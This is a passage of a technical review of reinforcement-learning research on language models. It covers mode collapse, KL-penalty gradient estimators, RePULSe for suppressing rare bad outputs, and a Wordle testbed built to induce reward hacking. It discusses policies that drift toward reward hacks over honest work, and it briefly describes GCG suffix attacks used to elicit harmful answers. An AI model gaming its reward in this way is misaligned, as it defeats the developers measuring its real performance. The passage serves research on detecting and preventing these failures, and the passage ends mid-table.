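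The update rule also matters when rewards differ. In the hacking example, the probability of honest work never rises above 69% under the natural gradient, and hacking overtakes it at time 11. The long honest phase under the plain gradient comes from that gradient's factor π_i.

Even under the plain gradient, that phase depends on which outputs share parameters. Suppose the 9% of honest answers are 90 different texts, each with a probability of 0.1%, and the 1% of hacks are ten such texts. If every text has its own logit, each hacking logit grows faster than each honest one from the first step, by 0.00092 against 0.00072, and honest work has no head start. It gets one only if its 90 texts share parameters, so that rewarding one also makes the others more likely. Language models share parameters between similar texts, but nobody has shown that this sharing separates honest work from hacking.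 *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), a theoretical paper with a different simplified model, reaches the opposite result, that reinforcement learning ends with a balanced distribution across answers.

### Adjusting the reward at the optimum

Developers often want a model to keep giving several good answers, such as when it writes stories or proposes molecules. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual KL-regularized objective works against this even if training finds its exact optimum. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same reference probability. When two answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the ratio of their reference probabilities,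 so an answer that was rarer under the reference policy stays rarer.

One test of the ratio formula used a small list of tokens with two good outputs. The first had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and the second had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. Under the formula, the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy preferred the first output at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

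Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every output that scores at or above a chosen threshold. It picks one of these good outputs, z, usually the one with the highest reference probability, and gives each good output y the reward

r(z) + β·[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so every good output becomes equally likely. Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards.

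GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA with a language model on a task with two correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, mostly 1, which the untrained model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and were still correct as often as the ordinary runs.

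The optimum doesn't fully explain the collapse in the ordinary runs. At the optimum, the two answers would keep the untrained model's ratio, so the policy would give only 1s only if that ratio was already extreme, and it could never come to prefer 2. But "mostly 1" implies that some runs settled on 2. These results fit better with Geodesic's account of sampled updates, in which an answer that happens to be sampled more often early in training is reinforced more, and so is sampled even more often later.

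The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests, using a reward model to score its answers. A second reward model, not used in training, gave average scores of 1.17 before training, 1.28 after RLOO and 1.32 after GRPO. MARA scored 1.45 with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 with KL(π_ref‖π) as the penalty. The average number of functionally distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after RLOO, 4.14 after MARA with the usual penalty and 4.62 after MARA with KL(π_ref‖π). The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the counts, so only MARA with KL(π_ref‖π) is clearly ahead of RLOO. A measure of diversity in meaning fell under every method, including MARA. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, REINVENT.

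MARA makes all answers whose reward passes the threshold equally likely, including those that don't deserve their reward. In the hacking example, a threshold of 0.8 would give honest work and hacking about half the probability each. That is better than the hacking-only policy that a weak KL penalty would produce, but far worse than the honest phase of the plain gradient.

### Dividing the reward by an outcome's probability

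Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loss of diversity to the training process. Their theorem is the plain-gradient formula for log-ratios given above. In their abstract, however, they describe log-ratios as changing linearly with the difference in reward, which is the natural-gradient rule. Under that rule, the log-ratio between equally rewarded outcomes wouldn't change.

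They also claim that the initial product of probability and advantage determines which outcome wins. The hacking example contradicts this for unequal rewards. Honest work starts with a product seven times as large as hacking's but eventually loses, consistent with the proof by Barzdukas and colleagues that the exact gradient always concentrates probability on the highest reward. The claim is more likely to hold when rewards are equal or when a run stops early.

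Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the factor π_i, so outcome i's logit changes at the rate r_i − π_i·Σ r_k. The policy stops changing when π_i = r_i/Σ r_k, so probabilities end up proportional to rewards, and equally rewarded outcomes become equally likely.

Inverse probability scaling removes the disadvantage of being rare, which helps rare hacks as well as rare good answers. In the hacking example, the policy would settle at 44% honest work and 56% hacking, and its hacking logit would rise faster than its honest one from the first step (0.98 compared with 0.64).

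Sinha and colleagues illustrate the method on a grid where 35 paths lead to one goal and seven lead to another with the same reward. Policies trained with ordinary GRPO, even with an entropy bonus, reached the first goal almost every time. With scaling, the policy kept reaching both goals about equally often. The result again depends on the policy's parameters. If all 42 paths started equally likely and each had its own logit, the exact plain gradient would keep the first goal five times as likely as the second.

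The researchers trained a language model, Gemma 3 4B, and measured its coverage, the share of valid answers that appeared in its samples. They used puzzles from the HypoSpace benchmark, which have finite lists of valid answers, so they could measure coverage exactly.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D block structures | 32% | 90% |
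| Boolean expressions | 10% | 61% |

These are large gains, averaged over five seeds. The 44% for causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of settings, and the others ranged from 18% to 42%, so the method is sensitive to tuning. The method estimates each outcome's probability from how often that outcome appears in one batch of answers. Those estimates would carry little information on open-ended text, where almost every answer is different.

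The drug-design results are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues report that on a task called ALL-AMIDE, REINVENT found about one molecule above the 0.80 threshold in 5,000 evaluations, while their method found 1,478. But GX-Chen and colleagues found that on a task of the same name, REINVENT needed only about 1,430 evaluations to find its first 100. Differences in setup may account for much of the reported gain.

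### Policies built into a language model

Geodesic cites experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues as an empirical demonstration of the mechanism. Lennie Wells worked on both projects, so they aren't fully independent. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 1,500 transcripts of two invented characters responding to multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly when the prompt carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B. Bob does the opposite. Both characters begin each response by giving their name. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

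Reinforcement learning on 480 prompts with label A then rewarded correct answers regardless of the names. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were the same. Training on label B had the reverse effect. The original Gemma model scored 65% on these questions, so training had mostly changed which character the model expressed rather than its ability to answer them.

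The pattern also appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and with two different question sets in place of the labels. In a larger version, the model learned 20 policies, each of which answered questions carrying three of six labels. After training on questions labelled A, D and F, it almost always used the one policy that answered all three, and its accuracy on the other labels fell to zero.

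These results show reward selecting among existing policies, but not what happens when policies are equally rewarded. On label A, Bob refuses and earns nothing, so any of the rules above would remove him.

A third experiment comes closer to testing whether training favours the more likely of two equally rewarded policies. Its policies answer questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refuse later ones. The fine-tuning data contained 80% Cutoff-2024, 15% Cutoff-2025 and 5% Cutoff-2026. The model was then trained on questions from 2025, which Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 both answer for the same reward. If the fine-tuned model reproduced their three-to-one ratio and training preserved it, Cutoff-2025 could have reached at most 75%. It reached 81%, which suggests that training favoured the more likely policy, though the margin is small. Further training on questions from 2026 brought Cutoff-2026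 to 96%, although it had started as the rarest policy. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as deliberately artificial. They separately varied the base model, the tasks and how the policies identify themselves, and found it hard to vary all three together.

Some evidence from less artificial training suggests that the starting policy matters. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares agents that carry out tasks on the command line. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, reinforcement learning improved scores on the training tasks but lowered them on other benchmarks, a pattern the paper describes as consistent with reward hacking. After fine-tuning on more diverse examples, with everything else unchanged, reinforcement learning improved scores on both. But the two starting models differed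 in their skills as well as their habits, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of starting probabilities.

Geodesic writes that its toy models "definitely aren't proof that we'll see these same effects in LLMs". It proposes giving a model a harmless trait, such as calling software bugs "goblins", in a chosen share of its answers, then training it with a reward that ignores the trait. If the trait starts in 60% of successful answers, it should become more common under the plain softmax gradient and stay at 60% under the natural gradient.

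## Checking gradient estimates against exact sums

Larger batches reduce the sampling noise that affected Geodesic's runs, but they don't correct a formula for estimating the gradient that is wrong on average. When every output can be listed, a researcher can compute the true gradient and check whether the formula's average matches it. This test depends much less on toy-model results carrying over to language models than the experiments so far did, because a formula that should work for any policy is wrong if it fails for one policy with two outputs.

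For example, in a language model the gradient of the KL penalty has to be estimated from samples, and a common way of estimating it is wrong.

### Estimating a value and estimating its gradient

Let u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), whose average over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discussed several ways to estimate this average, which practitioners now call k1, k2 and k3:

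- k1 = u
- k2 = u²/2
- k3 = u + π_ref/π − 1

Over many samples, the estimators k1 and k3 average to the true KL divergence, while k2's average is somewhat off. The estimates from k3, the non-negative correction that Amini and colleagues tested on film reviews, usually vary less than those from k1.

Schulman's aim was to measure the divergence, whereas a penalty has to reduce it. One method is to add the estimate to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises, and let the software differentiate it. But the software treats the sampled outputs as fixed. The true divergence depends on the policy in two ways, through u and through how often the policy produces each output, so its gradient has two terms. For k1 and k3,

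gradient of KL = average of (gradient of k) + average of (k × gradient of log π).

Using k as a loss gives only the first term. The other common method, subtracting k from the reward, gives only the second.

### The calculation with two outputs

Suppose the policy gives one output 80% of the time and another 20%, and the reference policy gives each 50%. The KL divergence is 0.193. Let z be the first output's logit minus the second's. The derivative of log π with respect to z is 0.2 for the first output and −0.8 for the second, and u is 0.470 and −0.916. The exact derivative of the KL divergence is therefore

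0.8 × 0.2 × 0.470 + 0.2 × (−0.8) × (−0.916) = 0.222.

It is positive, so a penalty should lower z and bring the policy back towards 50–50.

With k1 as the loss, the reference policy drops out of the derivative because it is fixed. Each sample contributes 0.2 with probability 0.8 or −0.8 with probability 0.2, so the average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The average is zero for any policy, because probabilities sum to one. The penalty therefore adds noise to the gradient without changing its average.

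With k3 as the loss, each output's contribution is multiplied by 1 − π_ref/π, which is 0.375 for the first output and −1.5 for the second. The average is 0.300, which is the exact derivative of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref‖π).

| Method | Average value | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| k1 as loss | 0.193 | 0 |
| k1 in reward | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| k2 as loss | 0.172 | 0.222 |
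| k3 as loss | 0.193 | 0.300 |
| k3 in reward | 0.193 | −0.078 |
| k3 in both | 0.193 | 0.222 |

k2 is the only estimator that gives the wrong value, but its gradient is correct. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore reports k3's value and trains on k2's gradient.

Putting k3 in the reward gives a derivative with the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. The penalty's gradient is the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π). The second divergence is subtracted and grows without limit as the policy's probability for an output approaches zero, so the penalty can reward the policy for collapsing. In the two-output case, it would drive the first output's probability from 80% towards 100%.

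A larger output space doesn't correct these errors. If a language model chooses among 100,000 tokens but assigns nearly all the probability to two of them, in the proportions above, the averages are almost the same.

### What the wrong gradient does to the final policy

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the k3 loss to the pseudocode for GRPO and suggest that open-source training projects such as TRL and Open Instruct may have similar problems. They also show where training with this loss ends up. The optimal policy under the opposite divergence is

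π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one.

In Gans's three-answer example at β = 0.01, replacing the correct penalty with the k3 loss raises the probability of C, the overrated bad answer, from 23% to 73%. Mean quality falls from 0.784 to 0.527, well below its level before training. The highest mean quality at any β is about 0.82 with the k3 loss, compared with 0.86 with the correct penalty.

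*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) explains this asymmetry. The correct gradient multiplies each output's contribution by u, which keeps growing as the output becomes more common than it was under the reference policy. The k3 loss multiplies it by 1 − π_ref/π, which can't exceed 1. When C has 23% of the probability, the multipliers are 2.45 and 0.91, so k3 holds C back much less. But k3 pushes much harder to restore outputs whose probability has fallen close to zero, so B keeps 3% of the probability under k3 and almost none under the correct penalty.

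### Tests on a hundred outputs

Tang and Munos checked these formulas on tabular policies with 100 outputs, repeating each experiment 100 times. They compared the estimates with the exact gradient, computed by summing over all outputs. As the number of samples grew, the error of the correct estimate kept shrinking, while the errors of the k1 and k3 losses levelled off.

They then started the policy far from the reference and trained it only to reduce the KL divergence. The k1 loss made the divergence grow, probably because its noise moved the policy at random. The k3 loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient. When they added a reward, the k3 loss converged to the optimum for the KL divergence in the opposite direction, as their formula predicts.

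Passing a test like this is weaker evidence than failing it. All the methods would pass if the policy equalled the reference, because every average derivative would then be zero. A formula can also be correct for single outputs and fail for sequences. Developers often apply the KL loss separately at each token, and Tang and Munos show that this leaves out how an early token affects the divergence at later tokens.

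Suppose the two outputs above are the first tokens of longer answers. The policy matches the reference for the rest of the answer if it starts with the first output, but differs by a KL divergence of 2 if it starts with the second. Making the first output more likely avoids some of that later divergence, which contributes −0.16 × 2 = −0.32 to the derivative. The derivative for the whole answer is therefore 0.222 − 0.32 = −0.098, so a correct penalty would raise z. A token-by-token loss, even with k2, still gives 0.222 and lowers z. A toy model needs outputs of at least two tokens to reveal this error.

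Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, used such a toy model before testing language models. Their policy generates sequences of zeros and ones, and the probability of the next one depends on how many it has already generated. The model has two parameters, and its exact KL gradient can be computed. They compared this gradient with estimates from 1,000 sampled sequences, and repeated this 200 times. Of the four methods they tried, only k1 in the reward had a low bias, while k3 in the reward had the highest.

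### Language models close to their starting point

In their first language-model experiment, Tang and Munos trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,500 maths problems and rewarded it for matching the correct answer. They compared methods by how much reward the policy gained at a given KL divergence. The k1 loss was the least efficient at every penalty weight, as expected for a penalty that has no effect on average.

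The correct gradient and the k3 loss gave similar results, even though the k3 loss also has the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two divergences were nearly equal. The two-output example supports this, because with a policy of 55–45 instead of 80–20, the correct derivative is 0.0497 and the k3 loss gives 0.0500.

The choice of gradient estimate made a clear difference when the policy started far from the reference, in an experiment where an 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The correct gradient, applied token by token, steadily reduced the divergence, while the k3 loss made little progress. The full gradient for whole answers worked even better, especially with techniques that reduce its noise.

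### How much damage the errors do

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. Putting k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every weight. This is unsurprising, because the gradient estimate has the wrong sign in the two-output case, but that case couldn't have shown how quickly a language model would collapse.

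The k1 loss made some Qwen runs unstable and destabilised Llama at every weight except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise may be responsible. But noise alone doesn't easily explain why Llama was stable at a weight of 0.1 and unstable at 0.05, since the noise is proportional to the weight.

Liu and colleagues found no such instability. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a penalty weight of 0.5, runs with the k1 loss were almost indistinguishable from runs with no penalty. The k2 and k3 losses both restrained the policy, and k2 kept it somewhat closer to the reference. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that in diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining it, the k1 loss made the gradients grow uncontrollably, k3 was also unstable, and k2 trained smoothly. The k1 loss has a zero average gradient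 in all these experiments, but its effect ranged from almost nothing to a failed run.

Shah and colleagues also compared the two methods that trained stably, k1 in the reward (correct) and k3 as a loss (incorrect). The correct method did better with both models. For Qwen, its average relative advantage was 6% on maths tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16% on maths and 4% on the science questions. The two-output calculation could not have predicted the sizes of these gains or explained why the larger gain came on different subjects for the two models.

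The cause of the advantage is also uncertain. Shah and colleagues found that Qwen's entropy was lower with the correct method, but they say this doesn't directly explain the better scores. It might explain part of the improvement, because they scored randomly sampled answers, and these can become more accurate even when greedy answers don't, as in Wang's experiments. Shah and colleagues could test this by scoring greedy answers from both of their policies.

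The two methods may also restrain the policy by different amounts at the same β. Larger weights reduced performance in these experiments, so a method that restrained the policy less could have performed better for that reason alone. Comparing rewards at equal KL divergence, as Tang and Munos did, would largely remove this problem.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the gradient itself matters. Shah and colleagues put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. After 150 steps at β = 0.1, Qwen's results were similar to those with k1 in the reward and better than those with k3 in the loss alone. The small calculation correctly predicted which change would fix the method, but not how much it would help.

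### Samples from an older policy

Large training runs often update the policy several times on each batch of answers, so later updates use samples from an older policy. k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss are then no longer exactly right unless the developer corrects for the change in probabilities. An inexact penalty can still be useful. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the Countdown number game with samples from policies that were many updates old, runs with k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss remained stable, while runs with the other two methods or with no penalty did not.

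*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the AI company DeepSeek, describes a correction for this. It multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability for a token to the older policy's, then differentiates the product. If the two policies are equal, the ratio is 1, but its gradient adds the missing term. In the two-output case, this gives 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222. The correction is applied token by token, so it still omits the effect on later tokens.

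According to the DeepSeek report, the original k3 loss gave noisy updates and unstable training, particularly when a token was much less likely under the policy than under the reference. The report also says that a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the runs with no KL penalty did best, ahead of those with the correct gradient.

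## A real language model limited to two-token outputs

Researchers can also get exact measurements from a pretrained language model by limiting it to very short outputs. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave DistilGPT2, a small public model, the single prompt "This man is a" and let it write at most two tokens. They wanted to know how far reinforcement learning lowers the probability of bad outputs that are already rare, which is hard to estimate from samples.

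The reward was a toxicity classifier's score for "not toxic". To measure true quality, the researchers picked 19 tokens by hand, mostly swear words, and counted an output as bad if it contained any of them. They did not use this list in training.

### Adding up the bad outputs

DistilGPT2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion two-token outputs. About 1.9 million of these contain a listed token. If B is the set of listed tokens, the total probability of a bad output is

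P(bad) = Σ π(a) over a in B + Σ π(a)·[Σ π(b|a) over b in B] over a not in B.

One run of the model on the prompt gives the probability of every first token, and therefore the first sum. Running the model once more after each of the 50,238 acceptable first tokens gives the probabilities of all possible second tokens. For example, if the first token has a 0.1% chance of being listed, and the second has an average chance of 0.2% after an acceptable first token, the total is about 0.3%.

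About 50,000 runs can replace 2.5 billion because the definition of "bad" depends only on which tokens appear. The same runs would also give the policy's exact entropy, and a matching set from the untrained model would give the exact KL divergence. The exact average reward can't be computed this way because the classifier has to score each complete output separately. At 10,000 outputs per second, scoring all 2.5 billion would take about three days per measurement. Zhao and colleagues instead estimated the average from 500 samples.

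### Why ordinary training stalls

Zhao and colleagues trained the model with two standard policy-gradient methods, RLOO and PPO. Both reduced the probability of bad outputs quickly at first, then made little further progress. Their own method, RePULSe, kept reducing that probability throughout training and finished at a much lower level. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward.

The policy gradient explains the stall. Suppose a tabular policy has one good output and one bad output, with probability p for the bad one and a reward difference of 1. Under the exact gradient, the log-odds of the bad output fall at the rate 2p(1 − p), so progress slows as p shrinks. Reducing p from 10% to 1% takes about 47 units of time, from 1% to 0.1% about 450, and from 0.1% to 0.01% about 4,500. The same factor of π(y) that slowed the growth of a rare hack in Geodesic's three-action model slows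 the removal of a rare bad output here.

Sampling makes progress irregular as well as slow. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 500 outputs. If bad outputs have a total probability of one in 100,000, only about one batch in 200 contains any. Training on the other batches changes the probability of bad outputs only as a side effect of changes to other outputs.

DistilGPT2 won't follow the tabular model's timetable exactly, because its outputs share parameters and its optimiser, Adam, rescales the updates. But rare outputs still contribute little to its gradient.

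Rare bad outputs barely affect the average reward, so the nearly equal averages are not very surprising. Removing an output with a probability of one in 100,000 and a reward 10 points below average raises the average by only 0.0001. A developer who watched only the average reward would see no reason to prefer RePULSe.

### Searching for low-reward outputs

RePULSe adds a second loss to the ordinary one. This loss lowers the log-probability of outputs drawn from the distribution

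σ(y) = π(y)·exp(−γ·r(y)) / Z_σ,

where γ controls how strongly σ favours low rewards and Z_σ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula resembles the one for the KL-penalised optimum, but with the current policy as the reference and the sign of the reward reversed.

Suppose a bad output has a probability of one in a million and a reward 1.5 below everything else. With γ = 10, that output makes up 77% of σ. If the second loss has a weight of 0.1, it pushes the output's logit down about 50,000 times as hard as the ordinary gradient does. This push also fades eventually, because the output's share of σ drops to 3% once its probability has fallen to one in 100 million.

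Sampling from σ directly would require computing Z_σ, a sum over all outputs, so Zhao and colleagues train a second language model, q, to imitate σ. This builds on *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao et al., 2024), which used a learned sampler to draw undesirable outputs from a pretrained model.

At each step, q generates a batch of outputs and the reward model scores them. Each output gets a weight proportional to π(y)·exp(−γ·r(y))/q(y), which corrects for the remaining difference between q and σ. Dividing the weights by their total cancels Z_σ. The weighted outputs are used to move q closer to σ and to identify outputs the policy should produce less often. The policy also generates a second batch for the ordinary update. Since each step needs two batches, RePULSe makes half as many policy updates as the standard methods for the same number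 of samples.

The second loss has the same average gradient as ordinary training on a harsher reward, r(y) − (α/Z_σ)·exp(−γ·r(y)), where α is the loss's weight. In a toy model with exact gradients, a researcher could therefore use this reward without needing q. With sampled gradients, the harsher reward has no direct effect on a bad output until the policy produces it.

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with a simplified version of the harsher reward, in which a constant replaces α/Z_σ. In two-token runs with a strong KL penalty, RePULSe reached a lower probability of bad outputs at a similar *return*, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. This suggests that searching for bad outputs helps, but the comparison used only three seeds. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of searching, because Z_σ shrinks as low-reward outputs become rarer, so RePULSe's penalty grows during training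 while the simplified reward's penalty stays fixed.

Zhao and colleagues first tried an ordinary policy gradient on samples from σ, comparing each output's reward with the average for σ. Since most of these outputs were bad, the gradient raised the probability of the less bad ones, and the policy soon learned to write low-reward text. The final loss instead lowers the probability of every sampled output.

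### What the trained model wrote

When trained without a KL penalty, RePULSe's policy typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor" near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to a quirk of the classifier and the lack of a penalty to keep the text fluent. The policy was very safe by the word-list measure, but its outputs were useless, and the average reward didn't show this.

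KL weights of 0.1 and 1 gave nearly the same results as no penalty. With a weight of 10, the policy produced phrases such as "good man" and "college professor". With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives positive probability to every output that the untrained model could produce, so making bad outputs less likely than they are under that policy unavoidably lowers the return.

The word list also has gaps. Without the penalty, q typically produced phrases such as "member ass" late in training, and with the penalty it sometimes produced "massive prick". Neither phrase contains a listed word, so the exact probability of bad outputs can become tiny while similar insults go uncounted. Rerunning the sum with a longer list would show whether RePULSe had suppressed insults in general or mainly the listed words, and would take about 50,000 more runs of the model.

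### Longer outputs

Zhao and colleagues then trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts each, a mixture of ordinary requests and attempts to obtain harmful answers. Exact sums were impossible with outputs this long, so they estimated the probability of bad outputs from samples on new prompts. They counted an output as bad if its reward was below a threshold, which they chose by reading examples.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
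|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL weight | 0.2 | 2 |
| Threshold for a bad output | −5 | −7 |
| Test samples per seed | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Seeds | 10 | 5 |

The results plot average return against the estimated probability of bad outputs for several settings of each method. For the larger model, RePULSe gave better trade-offs between the two than the standard methods. For the smaller model, it did so only where the probability of bad outputs was low. RePULSe also beat a version that used the same second loss but drew its samples from the policy, which is better evidence that the second model itself helps. In these comparisons, RePULSe made two passes through the prompts and the standard methods made four.

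Like the two-token experiment, these results show a benefit from RePULSe, but they are weaker evidence that the standard methods stall. Doubling the standard methods' training from two passes to four improved their results only modestly, as expected if they had stalled, but a strong KL penalty can also stop progress. At the optimum for the larger model's KL weight, an output with a reward 5 points below the alternatives keeps about 8% of its original odds relative to them, so some of that model's bad outputs may remain even at the optimum. At the smaller model's weight, such an output keeps only about one part in 10¹¹ of its original odds, so any bad outputs that remain suggest incomplete training or a failure to generalise to new prompts.

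The samples also can't measure very low probabilities. As a second measure, Zhao and colleagues used the average return of the worst 0.01% of outputs for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger one. They chose these percentages so that the rewards would be similar to those below the thresholds, which suggests that bad outputs had roughly those probabilities. At a probability of 0.01%, a seed's 50,000 samples would contain about five bad outputs.

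A more serious weakness is that the same reward model trains the policy and determines which outputs count as bad. If the policy learned to write harmful text that gets a high reward, it would look safe. The two-token experiment avoided this problem because its word list was independent of the classifier.

The 20-token limit may also hide harmful answers. When someone asked how to steal a friend's car, the smaller model trained with RePULSe began with a compliment and continued, "As a conversational AI, I don't have personal experiences or emotions, but". The output ended there, before the model had refused or helped. With 100 tokens, the larger model clearly refused the same request.

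RePULSe's advantage also depends on how close training is to convergence. Training takes longer with weaker KL penalties, and in that setting two passes of RePULSe could beat two passes of the standard methods but did much worse than four. Developers who can't train close to convergence may therefore do better to spend the extra computation on ordinary updates. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to win with enough training, as it did in the two-token experiment, but they didn't test this on the longer outputs.

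### The adversarial tests

Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained chat models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds apparently meaningless text to a prompt to get a harmful answer. For each of ten harmful prompts, GCG adjusted a ten-token ending to the prompt over 250 steps to make a chosen harmful opening more likely. The model then wrote 1,000 answers, and the attack counted as successful if any of them scored below the threshold for a bad output.

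RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate at a given average return, but for the larger model the reduction was clear only when the second loss had a higher weight. Ten hand-picked prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

The test also partly measures the same thing as the earlier one. If each answer to an attacked prompt has a one-in-1,000 chance of being bad, the attack succeeds 63% of the time. At one in 10,000, it succeeds 10% of the time. Making bad outputs rarer in general could therefore greatly improve the test result, even if the attack still raised their probability as much as before.

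### What pretraining adds, and what two tokens leave out

The two-token experiment starts from more realistic probabilities than an artificial toy model does. Pretraining determined how likely DistilGPT2 was to write each insult, whereas Gans chose the 2% probability of the worst answer in the three-answer example.

The outputs also share parameters, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how much this contributed to the results. A researcher could find out by training a tabular policy from the same 2.5 billion starting probabilities and comparing it with the language model. If RePULSe's advantage were much smaller in the tabular policy, most of it would depend on generalisation between outputs.

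However, q has only one distribution to learn here because there is only one prompt. Given many prompts, it would have to find the bad outputs for each, including prompts it hasn't seen. Computing the exact sum would also take more compute, with 20,000 prompts needing about a billion runs of the model for one measurement. Some failures also depend on a rare prompt. Wu and Hilton studied such failures, and one of their approaches searches for inputs that lead to a rare output. RePULSe takes the prompts as given and searches for bad outputs, so developers could combine it with a search for dangerous prompts.

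With a third token, computing the sum for a single prompt would take about 2.5 billion runs. Two tokens are enough for an insult but not for instructions, a false argument or a refusal that later turns into help. Restricting a model to a short list of actions at each turn is another way to study longer behaviour while keeping its choices countable.

A richer definition of harm would also remove the shortcut that lets the calculation run with little compute. If whether a word is harmful depends on its context, a judge has to score whole outputs, and the exact result is only as accurate as the judge's scores.

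Better-trained models may also be harder for RePULSe to improve. Zhao and colleagues note that q has little to learn from when a model rarely writes bad outputs. In their experiments, q started from models that wrote bad outputs often enough for the search to begin.

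## A language model playing Wordle with 156 allowed words

In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, plays the word game Wordle. The player has six attempts to guess a secret word. After each guess, each letter's tile turns green if the letter is in the right position, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey if the word doesn't contain it. All guesses and secret words come from a list of 156 words.

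The study was meant to test whether developers could recognise reward hacking from records of an older policy's games, without letting the new policy play. This required a policy that hacked its reward, and seven attempts to produce one by reinforcement learning failed. The study was exploratory and self-published, and used a single random seed.

At each turn the computer can calculate the model's probability for every permitted word, so the distribution of the next guess is known exactly. There are too many whole games to list, because six guesses without repeats allow 156 × 155 × 154 × 153 × 152 × 151 sequences, or about 1.3 × 10¹³. Average scores therefore have to be estimated from sampled games, as in the weakest degree of exactness described earlier. With 200 games and a win rate near 50%, the standard error of the win rate is about 3.5 percentage points.

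### Rewards from coloured tiles

The original model won too rarely to learn from GRPO, because a group of games without a win provided little training signal. It was therefore first fine-tuned on 24,000 examples from a scripted player that favoured words consistent with the tiles so far. This fine-tuned model is the starting policy for everything that follows. An honest policy was then trained from it using GRPO and a reward mainly for winning.

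The true score is higher the fewer guesses a player takes to win. The proxy rewards are based on coloured tiles instead. One makes a green tile worth twice as much as a yellow one, another makes them worth the same, and a "yellow-heavy" proxy makes yellow worth more than green. Under the yellow-heavy proxy, a player who knows where a letter belongs can earn more by putting it somewhere else.

Each proxy had to pass two plausibility checks before it was used for training. The honest policy had to earn at least 1.5 times as much proxy reward as a random player on the same 150 secrets, and the proxy's correlation with the true score had to be at least 0.30. A proxy that rewarded only yellow tiles served as a negative control.

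| Proxy | Honest policy's reward ÷ random player's | Correlation with true score | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green worth twice yellow | 2.41 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Green and yellow equal | 1.91 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Yellow-heavy | 1.72 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Yellow only | 0.79 | −0.16 | No |

A second check, done after training, counted a policy as hacked only if it had a higher average proxy reward per guess and a lower true score than the starting policy. This is stricter than the definition of reward hacking used so far, which doesn't require true quality to fall.

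### Seven runs without hacking

The author made the reward easier to exploit from run to run. Runs 5 to 7 added up the tile rewards over the game instead of averaging them per guess, so longer games could earn more. Arrows in the table show the change from the starting policy, and dashes mark figures the post doesn't report.

| Run | Proxy | Reward per game | KL weight | Win rate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
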